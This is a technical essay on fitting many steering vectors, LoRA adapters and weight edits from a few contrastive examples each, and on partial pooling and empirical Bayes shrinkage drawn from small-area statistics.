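# Sharing information across related steering and editing tasks when each has few examples

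## Fitting many behaviour changes from few examples

A behavioural intervention is a change to a language model's weights or activations that alters one behaviour, such as how formally the model writes or which requests it refuses. Developers fit interventions from examples of the behaviour they want. They often want many interventions at once but have few examples for each, which raises the old statistical question of whether examples for one behaviour can help in fitting another.

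Suppose a team wants to make 50 changes to one model's behaviour. Some concern tone (warmer, drier, less apologetic), some refusal (decline to give drug doses, stop declining questions about household chemistry) and some format (no bullet points unless the user asks for a list). For each change, the team has five contrastive pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The team has 250 pairs in total, but only five bear directly on any one change.

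Real studies on this scale usually have more examples per behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also studied 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to personality traits. For each behaviour, they wrote five instructions to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or a neutral style, then combined every instruction with 20 questions to get 200 examples. This method works when someone can describe the behaviour in an instruction. It helps less when the five pairs are the only information about what is wanted, for instance when they record an editor's taste.

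### Ways to make one change

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Its weights are the numbers fixed in training, mostly arranged in large matrices, and they are the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. At each layer, each token has a vector of perhaps 4,096 entries, which later layers use and add to. A developer can therefore act on the weights, the activations or the input text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape and the activations to a path across it, so that fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, steering deflects the path, and prompting moves the starting point.

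Prompting takes the least work, because the team only writes "answer warmly" or pastes the five pairs into the context, and fits nothing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with a language model grading each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Prompting averaged 0.894, ahead of every fitted intervention. More recently, the best steering method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) beat prompting on all three models tested for persona traits, though not consistently on other tasks. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also shift the results, and 50 standing instructions would have to share one context.

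A steering vector is a vector added to the activations while the model runs. The simplest recipe takes a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, run the model on both halves of each pair, record the activations $a_L$ at one layer $L$, and average the differences:

$$v_L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_L(p_i,c_i^{+})-a_L(p_i,c_i^{-})\right]$$

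Here $p_i$ is a prompt, $c_i^{+}$ is a response that shows the behaviour, and $c_i^{-}$ is one that does not. The method needs no training. At run time, each activation $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v_L$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative value reverses the direction. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the two responses in a pair differed only in a single answer letter, and averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise.

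A trained vector has the same form, but the developer finds it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains the model itself. In the plainest version, which Wu and colleagues include in their comparison, the vector $w$ is the one that makes the desired responses most probable:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{t}\log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},x;\ h\leftarrow h+w\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the response's $t$-th token.

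An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. With these values, the adapter for a square matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, while the full matrix has 16,777,216, or 256 times as many. A steering vector of the same width has 4,096. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million LoRA parameters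 per behaviour, which must still be fitted from five pairs.

A rank-1 adapter is almost a steering vector. It adds $b\,(a\cdot x)$, a fixed vector $b$ multiplied by a number that depends on the input $x$. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, likewise describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight varies with the input.

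A weight edit also changes the weights, but the developer computes the change directly. Suppose a layer receives the activation $k$ and ought to output $v^{*}$ instead of $Wk$. The smallest change to $W$ that achieves this is

$$\Delta W=\frac{(v^{*}-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

One example is enough to determine the change. The change then affects every other input in proportion to that input's overlap with $k$, so an edit can be exact on its example and still wrongly alter the output for a prompt that resembles the example in ways unrelated to the edit.

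### Expressiveness against data efficiency

Expressiveness is the range of behaviour changes that a kind of intervention can produce. Data efficiency is how much of its full effect it reaches with few examples. More expressive interventions tend to be less data-efficient because of the trade-off between bias and variance.

The team's rule about bullet points shows both bias and variance. A constant vector that discourages bullets does so in every answer, even when the user has asked for a list. This error is bias, and it remains however many pairs the team writes, because no constant vector can encode the exception. A LoRA adapter can encode it, since the adapter's contribution depends on the input, but many different adapters fit five pairs equally well. Some respond to the request for a list, others to the prompt's length or subject. Which one training finds depends on which five pairs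 the team happened to write, and this dependence is the variance.

If a vector is fitted as a difference of means over $n$ independently drawn pairs, its expected squared distance from the vector that unlimited pairs would give is the total variance of a single pair's difference divided by $n$. Going from five pairs to 250 cuts it fiftyfold. Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept. If the warm reply is the longer one in all five pairs, the vector will encode length as well as warmth.

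| Intervention | Numbers to fit, one site of width 4,096 | Data efficiency, as rated by Ostermann and colleagues | Mean score in the comparison by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | none | strength | 0.894 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 4,096 | strength | 0.239 |
| Trained vector (best version) | 4,096 | mixed | 0.543 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | mixed | 0.615 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | weakness | 0.676 (smaller model only) |

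Among the fitted methods, those with more parameters score higher but are rated less data-efficient. However, the ratings are a qualitative reading of earlier work, and the scores come from 144 examples per concept, far more than the team has. Measured learning curves are needed to find how few examples it takes for the ranking to reverse.

Parameter count is also only a rough guide. The best trained vector in the table comes from a method that fits one vector both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. The plain trained vector, with the same number of parameters, averaged 0.026. Ostermann and colleagues warn that using fewer parameters does not translate directly into needing less data. Extra expressiveness does not always help either. In the study of image and video generators, a LoRA of the same size showed no detected advantage over steering vectors. A more expressive intervention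 is worth the trouble only for behaviours that the simple one cannot produce, and among the team's 50 behaviours, the conditional rules are the most likely candidates.

### Three degrees of pooling

Without pooling, the team fits each change using only its own five pairs. This gives 50 vectors or 50 adapters, each correct for its task on average but noisy.

With complete pooling, the team fits a single intervention to all 250 pairs. This makes little sense for a steering vector here, because one constant vector would have to make the model both warmer and drier, and the opposed directions would largely cancel. It is a serious option for an adapter, since a single LoRA can act differently on different inputs, provided the prompt shows which change is wanted. The baselines in *Zhyper* (2025) include one LoRA trained on all tasks and a separate LoRA for each task.

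Partial pooling lies between the two. The team still fits 50 interventions but pulls each toward what the 50 have in common. One way is to penalize the distance between each vector and the average of its group, such as all the changes of tone. With no penalty the fits are separate, and as the penalty grows the fits within each group merge. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) describes this effect for two data sets, where a large penalty makes the two estimates nearly equal and the result approaches the pooled estimate.

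Partial pooling lowers the variance of the team's estimates but adds bias. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) describes this tradeoff generally as combining a noisy but unbiased estimate with an informative, possibly biased reference point. The tradeoff is attractive with five pairs per task because the estimates are so noisy, but with 500 pairs they would hardly need pooling. Small-area statistics has a formula for how far to move each estimate. Pooling can also introduce a new bias, separate from any lack of expressiveness, because the refusal to give drug doses may drift toward the average refusal, which is milder.

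### What the tasks can share

At a minimum, tasks can share settings. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best at similar layers for all seven behaviours they tested, around layer 13 in the smaller of their two main models. A team could therefore choose the layer once, using all 250 pairs. Steering strength is harder to share. In Bas and Novak's experiments, most behaviours weakened as the multiplier grew past a moderate value, while a minority, mostly matters of formatting, gained from stronger steering. Tuning the strength also takes extra data. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose among them using graded responses to extra prompts, which a team with five pairs would also need.

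Tasks can also share a starting point. The team trains a common initial adapter, rather than starting each one at zero, so that a few training steps on any one task's pairs give a good result. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new one can be learned from few examples.

A shared subspace makes the stronger assumption that every steering vector is a combination of the same few directions, $v_j = Uz_j$, where $U$ is common to all tasks and $z_j$ belongs to task $j$. With ten directions, each task has ten numbers to estimate from its five pairs instead of 4,096, and all 250 pairs help to determine $U$. But the method loses any part of a behaviour that lies outside the ten directions, so it works well only if the behaviours overlap.

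Finally, the tasks can share a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network, in this case a steering vector, an adapter or an edit. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, define it as a function $\mathcal{H}$ that maps a task $t$ to parameters $\theta_t=\mathcal{H}(t)$. Each training task helps the hypernetwork learn this mapping. Fifty tasks are not many for learning it; Sun and colleagues trained on sets ranging from ten steering instructions to about 16,000.

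### Examples and descriptions

A hypernetwork takes information about the task as input, and studies differ in what they supply. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) uses a description in ordinary language, from which the network produces an adapter in one pass with no examples of the new task. Other hypernetworks use examples, such as MEND, cited in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which compresses a handful of them into a short learned prefix that the model takes as input.

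Studies often report fitting from descriptions and fitting from examples together as adapting to new tasks, but the two answer different questions. A system that works from descriptions shows that the model and the hypernetwork together already encode what "warmer" means. It gives no evidence about whether five pairs can convey something the description leaves out, such as how the team wants its warmth to sound. The prompting score of 0.894 is also a result for descriptions, because in that comparison a language model wrote the prompt from the concept's name alone, while the LoRA adapters learned from example responses. A useful experiment for the team would fit the same behaviours from the description, from the five pairs and from both together, since only the gain from adding the pairs to the description measures what they contribute.

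### What would count as success

Sharing succeeds if it lets a richer intervention have the same effect with few examples as it has with many, without making individual tasks worse. For the team, a LoRA adapter fitted on five pairs with help from the other 49 tasks should come close to one fitted on several hundred pairs without that help.

Beating a LoRA adapter fitted alone on the same five pairs is a much weaker test. That adapter may be so poor that a difference-of-means vector, or a prompt containing the pairs, does better than both it and the pooled version. In that case, pooling has improved a method the team had no reason to use. The scoring also has to measure damage to the rest of the answer. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering cut average coherence to 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting.

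Because of the condition about individual tasks, the average alone is not enough to judge the result. Training tasks together can make some of them worse, which is called negative transfer, and an average can hide this. If 45 of the changes improve but the model starts giving out drug doses again, the mean score rises even though the team cannot ship the result.

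## How many examples an intervention needs when fitted alone

A learning curve shows how an intervention's quality changes with the number of examples used to fit it. Information borrowed from other tasks could help a great deal if the curve for one task alone is still rising steeply at five or ten examples, but if the curve is already flat, more information from any source will add little.

### How quickly a steering vector settles

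Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly difference-of-means vectors stabilise as example pairs are added. The study covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with pairs taken from two-choice questions about an assistant's conduct and personality. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector at layer 13 from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Over 25 draws at each size, most behaviours averaged above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The number of pairs needed differed markedly between behaviours and tended to be smaller for those that the finished vector steered well.

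The team's five pairs per change are fewer than Braun's smallest subset. A rough calculation extends the curve down to that size. Let $\rho$ be the variance of a single pair's difference, divided by the squared length of the vector that unlimited pairs would give. If the pairs are independent, the similarity between a vector from $n$ of the pairs and the reference is about

$$\cos(v_n, v_{500})\approx\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho/500}{1+\rho/n}}$$

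A behaviour that just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs has a $\rho$ of about 31. For that behaviour, the formula gives 0.59 with 15 pairs and 0.38 with five. At 0.38, only about 15% of the vector's squared length lies along the reference direction, and the rest is noise. Behaviours that settle faster would do better, but a five-pair vector is a poor estimate for the slower ones.

Changing the prompts made the vectors converge with far fewer examples. Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question and recorded the activations just before the model's answer. Ten pairs then gave a similarity above 0.95 for most behaviours, presumably because the instruction pushes every pair in the same direction. However, these vectors steered about as well on average as those from other kinds of prompt, even though vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had similarities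 to each other of only 0.07 to 0.86.

Similarity to the reference measures only sampling noise, because the reference comes from the same method and has the same faults. Even with 250 pairs per vector, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

Braun traces these failures to the geometry of the activations. For behaviours that steer badly, the differences from individual pairs point in scattered directions, and the activations for the two kinds of response overlap along the steering direction. With enough pairs, the average difference becomes stable, but it still describes few of the individual cases. Pooling cannot remove this bias if it also produces a constant vector.

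### Steering against LoRA as examples increase

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, varied the number of examples for both steering and LoRA. Their method, SKOP, acts on attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each attention head gives more weight to an earlier token when that token's key vector $k_j$ matches the current token's query vector. Query-space steering adds a difference-of-means vector $r$ to the query at strength $\lambda$, which changes the score of token $j$ by

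$$\delta_j=\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

where $d'$ is the width of the head. An equal change to every score leaves the weights as they were, so only the differences between keys matter. SKOP removes the parts of $r$ that would draw attention away from the few tokens a head normally relies on, and it does this only in the 20% of heads most at risk.

The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers avoid common misconceptions. At every number of examples tried, SKOP steered about as strongly as plain query-space steering and much more strongly than a rank-16 LoRA. As the number of examples increased, LoRA's scores on unrelated abilities fell steadily, while SKOP's stayed level.

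In the main results for the same model, the TruthfulQA score was 46.1 without steering, 55.4 with LoRA, 66.1 with plain query-space steering and 65.9 with SKOP. The average over four tests of general ability fell from 59.6 without steering to 34.2 with LoRA, 26.6 with plain steering and 55.5 with SKOP. On a second model, Gemma-9B-IT, SKOP again scored higher than LoRA on TruthfulQA, 74.8 to 70.8.

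A shortage of examples cannot fully explain LoRA's weakness here, because adding examples did not fix it. The configuration may be part of the cause, since Luo and colleagues used one standard LoRA setup, applied to the matrices that produce queries and keys, and offer it only as a reference point. SKOP also had extra data, a calibration set of 4,000 general examples such as arithmetic problems and reading passages, although 250 were enough to recover much of the lost ability. None of these examples concerns a particular behaviour, so the team could use one set for all 50 changes.

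### Eleven tasks with ten examples each

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that LoRA improved steeply with more training examples. They compared four ways of changing a model on 11 tasks, including ornate vocabulary, step-by-step arithmetic, translation and refusal of toxic requests. Each task had 50 test prompts and ten training examples, each a prompt with a desired completion. They also repeated the fitting with 100 and 450 examples.

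Their own method, contextual steering, keeps the steering direction fixed and lets the strength depend on the input. At each layer it changes the activation $h$ to

$$\tilde h = h + \left(c\cdot[h\ \ 1]\right)d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction and $c$ is a trained vector that sets the strength. This has the form of a rank-1 adapter with its output direction already chosen. Hsu and colleagues took the direction from a probe, a classifier that detects a concept in the activations. They trained the probe on 200 labelled prompts for most tasks. Fixed-strength steering uses the same direction with one strength for every input. The other two methods are a rank-1 LoRA and ReFT, which trains a small change to the activations instead of the weights.

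| Model | Contextual steering | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed-strength steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 → 88.6 → 89.5 | 71.7 → 87.7 → 86.6 | 69.8 → 87.9 → 86.0 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 → 90.8 → 90.1 | 71.0 → 89.6 → 87.4 | 77.2 → 79.8 → 85.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 → 82.7 → 86.4 | 75.5 → 87.2 → 82.1 | 67.0 → 87.5 → 84.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 → 68.5 → 69.6 | 56.8 → 75.5 → 68.7 | 59.2 → 74.0 → 73.5 | 51.3 |
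| Mean of the four | 79.3 → 82.7 → 83.9 | 68.8 → 85.0 → 81.2 | 68.3 → 82.3 → 82.4 | 66.2 |

The arrows run from 10 to 100 to 450 examples, and each score is out of 100, averaged over the 11 tasks. Fixed-strength steering has a score only at 10 examples. From 10 to 100 examples, LoRA gains about 16 points and contextual steering about 3, which puts LoRA ahead on average. LoRA does not improve beyond 100 examples, so 16 points is a fair first estimate of how much pooling could improve an adapter with ten examples per task.

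LoRA's deficit at ten examples comes largely from one task, complying with harmful requests, where the training completions contain only the opening of a compliant reply. LoRA scored 2 or less on this task for every model, while contextual steering scored between 65 and 88. Without it, contextual steering's lead shrinks from more than 10 points to under 4 (79.1 to 75.5). The task could account for at most 9 of the 16 points that LoRA gained, so at least 7 came from the other ten tasks.

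The labelled prompts matter even more. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the probe's direction with a random one, contextual steering had only the ten completions to learn from, and its average fell from 79.3 to 61.9, below LoRA's 68.8. Its advantage at ten examples therefore depends on the 200 extra labelled prompts. These are easy to make because each needs only a label, not a written answer, but they are still data about the behaviour.

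Individual tasks differ far more than the averages suggest:

- For translation of English quotations into Chinese and French, LoRA reached 97 or 98 on the three larger models from ten examples, and fixed-strength steering stayed near 50.
- For ornate vocabulary, where the prompts explicitly asked for childlike words, LoRA averaged 36.5 over the four models and fixed-strength steering 81.8.
- For step-by-step arithmetic, fixed-strength steering averaged 42.0 and contextual steering 76.0, although both used the same directions.

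An expressive method can evidently learn some changes from ten examples, perhaps because the completions only have to show which existing skill to use. LoRA also did not get consistently worse with more parameters. Its average on the ten tasks without the harmful requests was 75.5 at rank 1, 77.5 at rank 4 and 75.5 at rank 8.

Hsu and colleagues also repeated the ten-example experiment with four random seeds, and the averages varied by less than two points. But the results for fixed-strength steering did not vary at all, which implies that every seed used the same ten examples. The repeats therefore don't measure the variance that matters most to the team, which is how much the results would change with a different set of ten examples.

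The gap between the methods is wider when side effects are counted. After training to refuse toxic requests, the models' scores fell by an average of 19.6 points across all 11 tasks with LoRA, 13.4 with contextual steering and 5.4 with fixed-strength steering. Much of LoRA's loss came from unrelated tasks such as rewriting film reviews.

### Expressiveness when data are plentiful

Testing the best a form of intervention can do requires fitting it on so much data that noise hardly matters. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* comes close to such a test, though on image and video generators rather than language models. It uses eight generators that other developers had already improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher score. For each, it freezes the original model and fits steering vectors that reproduce the improved model's predictions.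 The vectors vary by layer and stage of generation but are the same for every prompt.

These vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in score on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models. On the image model trained to draw legible text, they recovered 94.4%, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 97.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On a model trained on human preferences, the vectors and the LoRA both recovered 90.8%.

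A constant vector can help a model spell different words for different prompts because attention combines it with activations that already encode the requested words. When the image part of the network received the unsteered text activations instead, only 20.5% of the improvement in legible text remained.

The constant vectors did worse when the model had to learn a new subject. Six adapters had each learned a fictional person's face from ten images. Steering vectors fitted to reproduce these adapters recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial resemblance, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. The steered images often had the right general look but the wrong identity. Both the vectors and the LoRA learned from an adapter already trained on the face, so a shortage of images cannot explain why the vectors did worse.

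The fitting method also mattered. Constant vectors recovered 94.4% of the gain in legible text when fitted by gradient descent, but only 21.5% when computed by averaging the activation differences between the original and improved models. So a weak result from a difference of means does not prove that a constant vector is too simple. The same doubt applies to the translation task, where fixed-strength steering used a probe's directions and a single strength for all layers. A constant vector trained directly on the translations might have done better.

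None of this shows that steering vectors need few examples. Sixty-four distinct prompts were enough to fit the vectors for legible text, but the fit used about 10,000 images sampled from the improved model.

### When data are the bottleneck

The clearest sign that a method is short of data is that its score rises when it gets more examples. LoRA's score rises between 10 and 100 examples in the 11-task comparison, and difference-of-means vectors probably improve with more pairs up to about 100, at least in direction. In these ranges, examples from related tasks could substitute for the missing ones.

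If an intervention still scores poorly with ample data, the problem is its form or how it was fitted. If a constant vector fitted on 250 pairs still shifts half the test questions the wrong way, the task needs a different kind of intervention, or at least a different way of finding the vector. Hsu and colleagues' results on an arithmetic task suggest that the form was the problem there, because letting the strength depend on the input nearly doubled the score without changing the vector's direction.

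This suggests the team could use pooling in two ways. A constant vector probably suits changes of tone, and pooling could make its direction less noisy. Conditional rules, such as the one about bullet points, probably need an adapter, and pooling would have to supply much of what the adapter would have learned from another 90 examples. Pooling would help less with a task the model cannot yet do, since the other 49 tasks are unlikely to contain the missing knowledge.

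### Examples spent on tuning

The example counts on these curves exclude much of the data used to produce each point. In the 11-task comparison, LoRA used ten more examples to decide when to stop training. Contextual steering also used those ten extra examples, plus 200 labelled prompts for the probe and up to 100 more to choose the probe's settings. Its "ten-example" result therefore used up to 320 examples per task.

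Tuning the steering strength requires more examples, and choosing it from only a few test examples introduces further errors. For fixed-strength steering, Hsu and colleagues tried 20 strengths on each task and scored the answers, in most cases with a language model as judge. When they instead chose the strength that made the ten desired completions most probable, the average score fell from 66.2 to 43.8. Luo and colleagues also tried a range of strengths to get the best score on each steering task.

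The learning rate also has to be tuned. Hsu and colleagues used one rate for all tasks when training rank-1 LoRA, but needed a lower one for ranks 4 and 8. A team with five pairs per behaviour could hardly make such choices separately for each task, because holding back two pairs for validation would leave only three for fitting. The published scores at ten examples are therefore probably higher than a team would get by tuning and fitting on the same five pairs.

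## What small-area statistics shows about partial pooling

A national survey can estimate a country's average income accurately but be nearly useless for a single village, because only a handful of respondents live there. Statisticians call this the small-area problem. Interviewing enough people in every village would cost too much, so statistical agencies combine each village's figures with those of similar places, which they call borrowing strength. The team with 50 behaviours and five contrastive pairs for each has the same problem, because it has plenty of data in total but little for each estimate. The US Census Bureau once checked such combined estimates by counting everyone in a sample of places.

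### Stein's paradox

In 1955 Charles Stein showed that a district's own average is not the best estimate of its true mean when a statistician estimates several means at once and wants to minimize the total squared error. He published the result in 1956. Statisticians had long assumed otherwise, and had commonly used each area's own average for more than a century, according to *Kernel Mean Estimation and Stein's Effect* (2013).

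Willard James and Stein gave a simple formula in 1961. Take $m$ independent estimates $y_1,\dots,y_m$, each normal around its true value $\theta_j$ with the same known variance $s^2$. Their estimator shrinks all of them toward zero by one factor:

$$\hat\theta_j=\left(1-\frac{(m-2)\,s^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}\right)y_j$$

With three or more estimates, shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) points out that this holds even when the separate estimates are unbiased. The result also holds when the quantities are unrelated, which is why it counts as a paradox.

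The gain depends on the true values. If they are far from zero, the sum in the denominator is large, so the factor is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the estimates. Dennis Lindley therefore shrank the estimates toward their own average, which helps when the true values are close to one another. *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) treats Lindley's version as one case of shrinking toward a chosen subspace. All these guarantees apply to the total error, so a single estimate can still get worse.

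### The weight on a task's own examples

A model of how the tasks vary shows where the shrinkage factor comes from. Consider one number per task, such as one coordinate of each behaviour's steering vector. Each task's true value $\theta_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, so $\mu$ is what the tasks have in common and $\tau^2$ is how much they differ. The task's $n$ examples then give an estimate $y_j$, which scatters around $\theta_j$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$:

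$$\theta_j\sim N(\mu,\tau^2),\qquad y_j\mid\theta_j\sim N(\theta_j,\ \sigma^2/n)$$

The same division by $n$ applies to difference-of-means vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a version of this result for vectors that contrast a fixed set of concept examples with a growing set of random ones.

Given $y_j$, the log-probability of a candidate value $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

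$$-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(y_j-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2/n}$$

One term penalises distance from the common mean and the other penalises distance from the task's own data. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $\theta$ gives a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_j=w\,y_j+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

A weight of 1 means no pooling, and a weight of 0 means complete pooling. The weight on a task's own data rises as the examples accumulate, and it is higher when the tasks differ more. The expected squared error is

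$$E\,(\hat\theta_j-\theta_j)^2=\frac{\tau^2\,\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

An average over $n$ examples has an error of $\sigma^2/n$. Knowing $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ therefore reduces the error for each task as much as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra examples would, however many it already has.

### Estimating the common mean and the spread

We can estimate $\mu$ and $\tau^2$, which are unknown in advance, from all the tasks together. Combining the two steps of the model gives $y_j\sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2+\sigma^2/n)$. The average of the $y_j$ therefore estimates $\mu$. Their variance estimates $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, and subtracting the known noise variance $\sigma^2/n$ gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior distribution from the data instead of assuming it.

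The James–Stein formula follows with one refinement. Let $S=\sum_j(y_j-\bar y)^2$. Divided by $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, it has a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable has expected value $1/(m-3)$. So $(m-3)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(\tau^2+\sigma^2/n)$, and the weighted average becomes

$$\hat\theta_j=\bar y+\left(1-\frac{(m-3)\,\sigma^2/n}{S}\right)(y_j-\bar y)$$

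*Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) calls this the Efron–Morris rule, after Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, who interpreted the James–Stein estimator as empirical Bayes and popularised it with baseball batting averages. If the estimates lie closer together than noise alone would put them, the factor becomes negative and would flip the sign of every deviation. The "positive part" version replaces a negative factor with zero, which pools the estimates completely.

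A single mean ignores what the analyst knows about each task. The model can use this knowledge by replacing $\mu$ with a prediction $x_j^{\top}\beta$, where $x_j$ contains known facts (covariates) about task $j$ and $\beta$ contains coefficients fitted across all tasks. Then $\tau^2$ measures only the differences that the covariates do not explain. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) gives a stylised example in which predictions from a machine-learning model narrow the prior and thereby reduce the error.

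### Incomes in small American places

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the Census Bureau combined covariates with shrinkage in 1979 to estimate income per head for places with fewer than 1,000 people. The federal government used these figures to share revenue with local governments. Rao and Molina describe the data and results in *Small Area Estimation Methods, Applications and Practical Demonstration*.

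The income figures came from a 20% sample in the 1970 census. The standard error of a place's average was about $3/\sqrt N$ of the average itself, where $N$ is the place's estimated population, so a place of 100 people had an error of about 30%. Fay and Herriot worked with the logarithm of income, whose sampling variance is then about $9/N$. Their covariates were the average income of the surrounding county, housing values and incomes on 1969 tax returns, the last two for both the place and the county. To estimate $\tau^2$ within each state, they solved

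$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{(y_j-x_j^{\top}\hat\beta)^2}{\tau^2+9/N_j}=m-p$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients. The noise can differ from place to place in this equation, and the method does not need normal distributions.

Good covariates greatly reduced the weight on a place's own sample. In South Dakota, $\tau^2$ was 0.138 with county income alone and 0.014 with tax returns added. For a place of 200 people, whose sampling variance is 0.045, the weight on its own sample drops from 75% to 24%. The model-implied error drops from about 18% to 10%, compared with 21% for the sample alone. In Iowa, the full set of covariates reduced the estimate of $\tau^2$ to 0.000, which amounts to complete pooling onto the regression.

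The check came in 1973, when the Census Bureau counted everyone in a random sample of places and asked about their 1972 incomes. Fay and Herriot updated the 1970 estimates to 1972 and compared the average percentage errors:

| Population | Places | Own sample | County average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 22.0 |
| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 15.6 |

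Compared with estimates from each place's own sample, partial pooling cut error by 23% in the smaller group and 18% in the larger, although it did worse for seven of the 17 smallest places. The tested version limits how far an estimate may move from the place's own figure. With only 24 places, the averages are uncertain. The pooled estimates were also consistently too high. Rao and Molina trace this to the special census, which did not fill in missing incomes as the 1970 census had.

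A later program estimates the number of poor school-age children in each US county, and the government used its figures to allocate more than $7 billion for 1997–98. Estimates from the Fay–Herriot model differed from the 1990 census by an average of 16.4%, compared with about 26% for two methods that carried forward county patterns from the 1980 census. Neither of these two methods relied only on a county's own current survey, so the comparison is better evidence for the whole system, including its newer data and covariates, than for pooling alone.

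### The same arithmetic for a steering vector

Suppose in each coordinate of the team's steering vectors, the true values for the behaviours have variance $\tau^2=1$ around a known mean, and a single pair has noise variance $\sigma^2=20$. The average of five pairs has noise variance $20/5=4$, so partial pooling gives the behaviour's own data a weight of $1/(1+4)=0.2$, and the expected squared error is $0.2\times4=0.8$.

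| Pairs per behaviour | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With five pairs, complete pooling provides most of the improvement, and partial pooling adds a little. With 100 pairs, complete pooling is five times worse than using only the behaviour's own data, and partial pooling is barely better than using only that data.

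The ratio of 20 between noise and spread is plausible. If the common mean is near zero, this ratio implies a cosine similarity of about 0.93 between a vector from 100 pairs and one from 500. Most of the behaviours Braun measured had a similarity above 0.9 at 100 pairs.

Sharing adds as much information here as $\sigma^2/\tau^2=20$ extra pairs, so five pairs with sharing give as accurate an estimate as 25 without it. Five pairs would match 250 only if $\tau^2$ were about 0.08, which would mean the behaviours were nearly identical. Shrinkage toward a common mean therefore helps only modestly with a varied list of 50 changes.

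Having to estimate the mean and spread reduces this gain. If the team estimated both separately for each coordinate from the 50 behaviours, the Efron–Morris rule would have an expected error of 0.99 instead of 0.8. If all 4,096 coordinates had the same spread, the team could estimate $\tau^2$ almost exactly, and the error would be 0.86.

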